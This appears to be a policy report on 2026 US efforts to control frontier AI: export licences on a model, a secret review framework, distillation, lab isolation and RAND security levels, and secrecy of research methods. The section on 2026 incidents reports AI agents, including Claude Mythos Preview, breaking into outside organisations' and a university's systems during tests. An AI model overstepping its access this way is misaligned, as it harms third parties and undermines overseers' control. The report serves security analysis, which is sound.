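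The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick's order required a licence for every foreigner, regardless of nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown's lawyers find that the models' capabilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they find no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

The act requires an interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. In a letter from the U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Kessler's explanation that is-informed letters need no formal approval from other departments does not settle this, because it doesn't address how the technology was identified.

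It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could qualify. Export law already covers certain tools for cyberattacks, so instructions for building one could count as controlled technology, and giving them to a foreigner would be an export even if that person were in the United States. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, so to ban all foreign use, the government has to show that Anthropic's filters cannot keep those answers from users. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters can do this.

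The controls are weakest for models used over the internet. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and those opinions are still on its website. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, has not become law. BIS can defend its later rule on rented chips as a control on hardware, but it can't use that argument for access to a model, because the company selling access doesn't ship anything.

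Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. The order's withdrawal on 30 June left little for a court to overturn. A future commerce secretary could therefore send a similar letter to another company, and that company's lawyers would have no ruling on the June order to cite.

### Speech and due process

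A court might also consider the First Amendment, which protects speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. The panel treated his source code as speech and the licence requirement as an unlawful restraint on publication. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules, so the decision never became a firm precedent.

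A model's weights look less like speech than Bernstein's code did, because nobody can read them to learn an idea. American users could still argue that the order cut them off from information, since the model's answers look more like speech. The government would reply that it was restricting a tool's ability to break into computers, not anyone's opinions. That defence would work better for a filter on attack code than for a ban on every use of the model.

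Due process normally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something they have a legal right to. Anthropic had a stronger claim than a company waiting to release its first model, because it already had paying customers. It received no written evidence before the order took effect. Courts let officials act first in an emergency if a hearing follows soon, and Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials three days later. Judges would probably tolerate such a procedure more readily for a few days than for a year.

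### A voluntary review

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that Kessler and others treat as the normal route for new models. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and the government, receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

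The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, but it gives the NSA's director a great deal of discretion. FAS, an American science policy group, notes that the director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company did not want such a process to become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then cleared a public launch for 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

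Officials finished the permanent framework around 1 August and did not publish it, but sources described it to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials share the review. The sources did not know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

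The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index, which lists the framework as a seven-page Word document. The government claimed exemptions for it that cover classified information, material protected by another law, and privileged internal discussion.

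Secrecy about test questions makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a rival could learn what American agencies fear most. It is harder to see why the deadlines, the appeal procedure or the definition of a covered model should be secret. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), U.S. senators asked for a public framework in law. More than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to release the current framework, according to Semafor.

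### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion by late June.

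The best evidence for this argument is Kessler's reply when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate. He said BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the voluntary route, according to S&P Global. A company may legally decline the voluntary review, but it then risks an is-informed letter that could remove its product in an afternoon.

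The administration may also prefer an informal system because it lacks the power to create a formal one. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement that has no basis in statute. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. But the government would be in a weak position if a company refused and sued. The Brennan Center notes that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days end in disagreement.

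Licensing by agreement is also open to abuse. An administration could favour a friendly company's model or give a political ally early access, and outsiders would have no published rule to check the decision against. Days before the June order, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

The review could weaken the lead a government is trying to guard, a drawback its critics seldom mention. A laboratory uses its newest model to do research, so limiting employees' access to that model could slow work on the next one. Suppose a new model would raise a company's progress multiplier from 2 to 2.5. A month without it would lose the company half a month of ordinary progress. If the model would instead raise the multiplier from 10 to 25, the company would lose 15 months of ordinary progress.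 Chinese laboratories would meanwhile carry on as before, because the framework does not bind them. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's good graces, and that "China doesn't care about that."

The delay may be worthwhile, since a month of testing could reveal that a model is too dangerous to use, but officials could shorten it by starting tests before training ends. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has proposed that companies share intermediate versions with the government during training, partly because he thinks America could lose its lead after even a month's delay.

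### Distillation

To distil a model, a laboratory writes a large set of questions, records the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce them. Its model can gain much of the stronger model's skill on the kinds of question in the set, even though the laboratory has no access to the stronger model's weights or training methods. The results are better if the laboratory also obtains the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, because its own model then learns the steps as well as the result.

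The amount of text required can be small. A laboratory that wanted a million worked answers of 5,000 tokens each would need 5 billion tokens, which would cost $125,000 at $25 per million. That is about 0.05% of the tokens that OpenAI generates in a day. Spread over many accounts and several weeks, the requests would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business.

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models and have asked the government to help stop it. They also encrypt their models' reasoning to hide it. The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests that these defences have had some success, but Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reports that researchers found a flaw that exposed the full reasoning traces of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies had known about the flaw since May and had not fixed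 it when the researchers published in August.

The researchers also found signs that the developers of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, had used such traces, but they called the evidence inconclusive. Two models can resemble each other because one learned from the other or both learned from the same public text. Chinese laboratories also have capable researchers, so nobody can say how much longer the American lead would be without distillation.

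Fixing that flaw would cost far less than a worldwide ban on foreign users and would not drive away customers. Companies could also verify the identity of heavy users, share information about suspicious accounts and limit how much any new customer can extract. A licence requirement would add legal penalties, but a Chinese laboratory that already conceals itself by using false accounts or an American reseller would not apply for one. Legal pressure would work mainly on the resellers, whose assets and staff American courts can reach.

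A company can completely prevent outsiders from distilling a model by keeping it for internal use only. This fits a race driven by automated AI research, in which a model may be most valuable for building its successor. But the company gives up the income from selling the model, and the public and outside testers learn less about what the most capable systems can do.

### Open models, allies and revenue

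Access controls lose their value once anyone can download an equally capable model. The United States cannot recall Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the exploit at the centre of the June dispute. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six or seven months in cybersecurity, so a perfectly enforced ban would delay foreign access to a given hacking ability by roughly that long. Defenders could use those months to repair software if they had the model. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the June order because it had removed a tool they needed.

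Open models also have weaker safeguards. Transformer cites an estimate by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, that the open model Kimi K3 is about eight months behind the best closed models in biology. It refuses 27% of hazardous biological requests, while the top closed models refuse over 90%. A would-be attacker who loses access to a closed model may therefore switch to an open one that is slightly less capable but refuses far fewer hazardous requests.

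The framework excluded open models at first. Transformer reported that by mid-August the White House was planning to include them once they reached the hacking ability of Mythos. That could delay an American open model, but officials would have no control over Chinese developers' releases. They could forbid American companies to use Chinese models, which would protect those companies from hidden flaws, but people abroad could still use them.

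A ban on foreign users also hurts allies most. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and British users then lost the model along with everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are shifting more broadly from open politics to national security. An ally that expects to lose access without warning has a reason to build on models it can download, and many of the best are Chinese.

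Lost sales also affect the lead, because customers pay for the chips that train the next model. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when the order arrived, and it had filed for a stock market listing earlier that month. Investors who think a private letter can shut down a company's main product will want a higher return or invest less.

The government could avoid much of this cost with a narrower control. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that developers would know in advance whether they needed a licence. BIS could then exempt ordinary uses and users in allied countries, much as Lutnick exempted trusted partners on 26 June. Companies would first have to build the identity checks that Anthropic lacked on 12 June and have them working for millions of customers before a crisis began.

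## Cutting laboratories off from the internet and protecting model weights

Controls on who may use a model achieve little if a rival can copy its weights. The rival can then run the model on its own chips, without filters or identity checks, and nobody can take the copy back. Running a model also costs far less than training one. RAND (2024) cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

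In *AI 2027*, the White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. Real laboratories now have another reason to do so, because their own AI agents have broken into other people's computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that outsiders could steal the weights and that the company's models could hack their way out of its systems.

### From a filtered connection to an air gap

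The mildest restriction is a network filter that lets computers in the data centre contact only approved addresses. Anthropic configured its computing clusters this way during a security drive that began in April 2026. For tests of hacking ability, the company recommends a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model under test.

A laboratory can also limit how much data leaves each second, or install a data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction. An inward diode would let it bring in research papers and software, but its AI agents could not browse the web, because requesting a page sends data out.

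The strictest measure is an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. Staff then have to carry data in and out under supervision. For the highest level of security, RAND recommends rules that would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. An air gap prevents outsiders from reaching the weights just by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing program, but employees and tampered hardware remain risks.

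### The incidents and suspensions of 2026

Filters work only if they are set up correctly. In July, OpenAI agents reached outside systems during a test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside testing environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to escape. They had been told they had no internet access and may have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. Meta reported a similar misconfiguration in August.

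Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability, and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped, for several weeks, some of the riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Before resuming, it added a classifier that blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to leave its test environment.

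A wider review found more cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online science tool, found a flaw in one of the tool's scripts and used it to run commands on the university's server. In October Anthropic tightened its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company dropped some tests and moved others offline. Its new blocking tools stopped every case it had found, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since future cases may differ.

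On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if he is not satisfied by January.

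Outsiders cannot check this because nobody outside the company saw the original start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this criticism but still accepts that the company did change its schedule. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also suggests that Anthropic did not consider its existing protection good enough for its next model.

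### RAND's five security levels

How much security a laboratory needs depends on who is trying to break in. In 2024 RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier laboratories, and developed a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level describes the attackers a laboratory should be able to withstand and the measures it would probably need.

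| Level | Attackers to withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on a small number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
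| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is how much effort a state puts into one target. The most capable states can carry out the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year, but they can give only a handful of targets the priority that SL5 is meant to withstand. A model that greatly accelerates AI research would very likely be one of those targets. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection, since RAND defines it as security that could plausibly be claimed to stop most such top-priority operations.

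Extra layers help because any one of them can fail. If each layer failed in one attempt out of ten, and the failures were independent, two layers would both fail once in 100 attempts, and four would all fail once in 10,000. A single mistake that disabled several layers would remove most of that benefit.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

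No leading laboratory appears to have published where it stands on the scale. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres, the speaker could give only a personal estimate. Anthropic has described some of its measures. It has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its internal services must now verify each other's identity. These measures resemble RAND's for SL3, but they do not show that Anthropic has reached that level, which requires every measure on the list. They also fall well short of a completely isolated network.

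### Limits on uploads

A defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a file of several terabytes is impossible to memorise and hard to move without anyone noticing. If *S* is the size of the model and *r* the fastest rate at which data can leave, the time needed to copy the model out is at least

t = S / r

Copying a 3-terabyte model out of a laboratory over a connection capped at 1 gigabyte a second would take 50 minutes, and a security team might not even finish investigating an alert in that time. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would lengthen the transfer to about 35 days, giving the team many chances to notice and stop it.

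A laboratory can also base the cap on how long its staff need to detect an unusual transfer. If they need a week, the cap for a 3-terabyte model can be no more than about 5 megabytes a second. For a model a tenth of that size, the cap would have to be ten times lower. The cap also has to cover every place that holds a copy of the weights, which is one reason RAND recommends keeping them on few systems.

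An upload limit works even if nobody recognises the intruder. If the limit is built into the hardware, an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. RAND includes such limits at SL4, but the experts argued fiercely about them. Some thought they were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging.

Much of this disagreement may come from the different uses of a data centre, since one that serves customers has to send answers out. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day would amount to 40 terabytes, or 13 times the size of the model in the example. The average rate would be about 460 megabytes a second, fast enough to transfer the whole model in under two hours. The traffic actually comes from many data centres, and some of the tokens never leave, but a company serving customers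 from the same machines would still have to set a much higher cap than its security staff would like.

Research machines mainly send out measurements, charts and short reports, so they need to send much less data than machines that serve customers. A company could therefore keep its newest model on research machines with a strict cap on outgoing data, and serve older models to customers from separate machines. It could then no longer move chips freely between research and customers as demand changed. It would also have to keep the newest model off the market, or accept weaker protection once it went on sale.

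Upload limits do not protect smaller secrets. The 5 billion tokens a rival might want for distillation take up only 20 gigabytes, which could be uploaded in under six hours at a limit of 1 megabyte per second. A written description of a training method would take less than a second. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), such methods cannot be secured as a single file because they are also in code, messages and people's heads. A limit also would not stop an AI agent from attacking an outside computer, since a few kilobytes of commands may be enough. Preventing such an attack requires a filter or complete disconnection.

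### The cost to research

RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Researchers would work on restricted devices and run only approved software, although AI research relies heavily on free code from the internet. Specialists would have to audit the code built into each device before anyone could use it for sensitive work. At SL5, all software and hardware would have to come from the laboratory itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system failed, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault.

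Isolation also makes collaboration harder, because researchers who are not allowed to see the weights cannot easily help colleagues who work with them. RAND thinks that well-designed software could reduce this problem by letting many researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

AI agents in a laboratory cut off from the internet could no longer look up documentation and recent papers online. The laboratory could give them a stored copy, but it would become outdated and would lack anything nobody had thought to include. This loss matters more as agents take over more of the research.

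Estimates of the total slowdown vary widely, and RAND found that the measures most likely to hurt productivity were also the most controversial. Anthropic's security drive gives some idea of how much even far smaller changes can disrupt work. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its earlier work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most had done so by early summer, two or three months after the drive began.

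Whether a slowdown lengthens or shortens a lead depends on what it prevents. Suppose security measures reduce the leader's progress by a fraction *s*, and that without them the rival would steal a model that raised its progress multiplier by *k*. If the leader's multiplier is *m*, the measures make the gap grow faster as long as

m · s < k

A government can reduce a lead by protecting it too heavily. With a multiplier of 25, as in the August 2027 scenario, a 20% slowdown from security measures means the leader loses 5 months of ordinary progress each month. If a stolen model would raise the rival's multiplier from 4 to 10, the measures deny the rival 6 months of progress in the same period, so they are slightly better than no measures. At a 30% slowdown, the leader loses 7.5 months, which is more than the rival would have gained. This calculation understates the value of security because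 it omits what the rival could do with a stolen model besides research, such as hacking.

### Why late security costs more

The same calculation favours acting early. If a company stopped all research for six weeks to rebuild its systems, it would lose less than three months of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 1.9, the rate METR measured at Anthropic, but nearly three years at a multiplier of 25. Amodei already calls a six-week delay to one model "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

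Some of this work cannot be sped up, even with more money. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for frontier laboratories. The first version contains 43 measures and sets a target of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead.

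Retrofitting data centres may not be enough. A July 2026 SecurityWeek article on the risks of AI data centres concludes that existing data-centre designs cannot serve as a blueprint. The standard also leaves open whether companies can secure the connections between sites. If they cannot, they may have to move large amounts of data on physical media, and training one model across several data centres would become very difficult.

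In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 design that a company could build now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes. It is for running finished models, and RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. It would suit AI agents that write code or analyse results, but automated AI research also involves training new models, which this design is not meant for.

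Companies hesitate to pay for these measures before they need them. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit project behind the standard, has more than 50 participants from laboratories, chip companies, government and elsewhere. It wants laboratories to make the slow preparations now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, 2026). They would avoid most of the daily inconvenience until the danger justified it.

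In the August 2027 scenario, OpenBrain would make 150 months of ordinary progress during the six months it took to switch, and it could not undo any theft in that period. The decision to switch would have to come well before the lead began to grow quickly, when the evidence for it would be weakest. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, which would at least stop each company from waiting for its competitors to bear the cost first.

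### What a government can order

No American law appears to have been written to let officials order a private laboratory off the internet, and the government's technical guidance is voluntary. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. As the law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft offers recommendations, which would bind a company only if a contract or a law required it to follow them.

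The government could most easily get laboratories to improve their security through contracts. The Defense Department already requires cloud companies that handle secret information to meet the IL6 standard, and the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a list of measures for AI laboratories, builds on that standard. The government could demand similar protection from any laboratory that wanted its business. But a company can turn down a contract, and a contract that covers only the government's copy of a model would not require any changes to the laboratory's research machines.

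Laboratories must do classified work in facilities that meet government rules, usually on separate networks. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence. Moving a whole research programme into such facilities would provide strong isolation but exclude staff without security clearances, including many foreign researchers.

The government also has informal leverage. After the June order against Fable 5, a laboratory would have to take seriously any hint that its next model might need an export licence unless it improved security. The White House's voluntary framework gives the government less leverage, because its high-security period lasts at most 30 days and a rival might want to steal a model at any time.

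*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would let the government block the training or use of a model above certain capability thresholds if security had not kept pace. Officials could use such a law to delay a training run until the laboratory had isolated the machines that would hold the weights. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece that summarises the proposal, testers would try to get past the protections on weights and algorithmic secrets. The piece objects that many of the likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Congress could address this objection by assigning the testing to a government agency, if the agency could hire enough people who know how to break into a data centre.

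## Secrecy about research: classification, publication limits and closed projects

A laboratory that guards its weights perfectly can still lose its lead if a rival learns how it trained the model. The rival can use a training method for every later model, whereas copied weights give it only one model, which soon becomes outdated. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made chatbots much more useful. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, though it would still have needed its own chips and engineers.

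### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

Many methods can be explained in a few sentences, unlike model weights, which take up terabytes. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind most of today's language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

Many people also have to know a method in order to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1% chance of giving it away in any year, independently of the others. If *n* people know the method, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

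(1 − 0.01)^n

With 10 people this is about 90%, and with 100 it is 37%. RAND therefore treats compartmentalisation (telling people only what their own work requires) as the main defence. RAND's two lowest levels of protection are ordinary good practice. The two highest would probably involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects these measures to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because they have to cover people and conversations as well as a file.

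A rival may also find the method without stealing it. Competitors can work out some methods from the finished product, and independent research will eventually produce others. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If a secret method halves the compute, a rival working at that pace would need about eight months to achieve an equal saving, but a rival with a progress multiplier of 10 would need only about 24 days. Secrecy therefore gains less time as the rival's research speeds up, although the leader also gets more done in each day it gains.

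### What American law can keep secret

The US government has four main legal tools for restricting technical information, all of them older than modern AI.

| Tool | Trigger | Whom it binds | Reach over private AI methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | An official decides that disclosure would damage national security | People with authorised access | Only work the government owns, controls or commissions |
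| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that a defence agency considers harmful to disclose | The applicant | Only methods a laboratory tries to patent |
| Atomic Energy Act | The creation of certain nuclear information | Everyone | Only nuclear information |
| Export controls | A transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner | Whoever makes the transfer | Unpublished methods, if BIS decides to control them |

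Ordinary classification mostly concerns the government's own secrets. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). President Obama's 2009 order kept a similar limit. Ordinary classification therefore does not cover a laboratory's privately funded research, but the government could change that by paying for the research on terms that give it ownership or control.

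The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors. If the head of a defence agency believes publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and forbid the applicant to reveal the invention. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 orders in force that year. Of the 132 new orders, 39 applied to private inventors whose work the government had no claim to. Inventors can ask for compensation, but the House committee found only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders.

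A company can avoid the act by not applying for a patent. The House committee's report describes a paint the US Navy developed during the Second World War that kept ships' hulls clean for 18 months. The Navy's patent lawyer later testified that he could give anyone a barrel without fear that they would soon work out how to make it, but a patent application would disclose the whole method. Avoiding patents suits AI laboratories for a similar reason, because they can sell access to a model while keeping the training method to themselves.

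The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter. Under its "born secret" rule, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is a student who has never seen a government document. The government can prosecute people who pass it on with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States, and can ask a court to stop them beforehand. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule could cover a model's instructions for building a bomb, and perhaps the weights of an open model if users could extract such instructions from them. The rule would not cover better training methods.

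Export controls are the closest legal fit for keeping AI training methods secret. Telling a foreign colleague in California about a controlled method is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. BIS has no general control on training methods, but could add one or send a laboratory an "is-informed" letter requiring a license. Its regulations exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. This exempts a university group that plans to publish, but not a company that keeps its methods secret. BIS could stop the company from sharing a method privately with a foreigner, but under the present regulations the company could still publish it.

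No existing law clearly allows officials to stop a laboratory from publishing a method it developed with its own money. Congress would have to pass one, perhaps based on the Atomic Energy Act, and courts would have to decide whether it violates the First Amendment. Frontier laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so such a law would mainly affect universities and companies that release open models.

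### The physicists' silence

Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous research secret without a law requiring it. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to cause a chain reaction, and asked colleagues in several countries to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its measurements that spring, and the plan failed. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a more successful system, in which journals sent papers on fission to a committee that decided which ones to hold back.

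The silence may have slowed the German bomb project. Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's result would have helped the German project.

In the Soviet Union, the halt in publication drew attention to the research it was meant to hide. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear research within a year, partly because of Flyorov's letter and partly because its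 spies had reported on the British project.

Frontier laboratories already publish little about how they train their models, so a rival would learn less from a new halt in AI publishing. It would learn more if university researchers who had published regularly on one technique all stopped at once. The government would also have to persuade those researchers to accept secrecy. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, explains that many leading academics accepted controls on science after 1945 because they had worked on the secret wartime project themselves. Few AI researchers have done comparable work.

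### Cryptography and voluntary review

In the 1970s academics began to study cryptography, a field the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had to itself. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that the cryptographers it published might be breaking export law. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

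In April 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order imposed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. After press coverage, the agency reviewed the order and found it unjustified because the material had already appeared in print. Its director, Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error and pointed out that there would never have been one if Davida had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. The agency's reviewers disagreed in a second case, over a device that scrambled radio conversations, and Inman chose secrecy.

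Inman wanted a power over cryptography like the one the Atomic Energy Act gives over nuclear information. The NSA also tried to fund cryptography research. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it would not pay for parts of his project because the NSA wanted to. Adleman refused the NSA's money, partly because he feared the agency would later classify his work. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA had judged that publishing the likely results openly would seriously harm national security.

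Congress did not give the NSA the power it sought. According to The Encryption Compendium, the agency instead set up a voluntary system in which researchers could submit papers for review before publication. They could ignore its advice, and open research continued. Ciphers from that research now protect online banking and shopping, and a strict secrecy law might have delayed this benefit by years.

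Voluntary review would probably work better for AI in one respect, because a few companies do most of the frontier research and already want to keep it secret. But all of them would have to agree, and a company that builds its business on open models has a reason to refuse.

### The Progressive case

The strongest secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act, has also been difficult to apply in practice. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public sources to write an article for *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Act, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. A federal judge reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction against publication, as Zhang and Henderson describe.

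While the magazine appealed, other people worked out much of the same information. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing it, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November, about six months later than planned. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

The judge was willing to stop publication, which suggests that a court might accept a similar law for AI if the danger were as plain as that of a hydrogen bomb. The government would find it much harder to justify suppressing a training method that makes a model 10% cheaper. The lawsuit also drew attention to the article and encouraged others to reconstruct its contents. Such reconstruction would be easier today with AI systems that can search and combine public papers.

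### A closed national project

Officials could avoid the legal limits by bringing the research into a government project, since the government could then classify it in the ordinary way as work it owns or commissions. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the secure buildings in which American agencies handle their most sensitive information. These buildings have armed guards and air-gapped computers, and staff may not bring phones or fitness trackers into some areas. Few people can enter more than one working area. An AI project would probably need still more protection.

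Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the main argument for this kind of secrecy in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that huge investments in chips and talent would be wasted if China could steal the weights or the key methods, and that laboratories protect both no better than ordinary software start-ups do. Anthropic's 2026 security drive makes that description somewhat dated, but normal practice is still far from RAND's two highest security levels.

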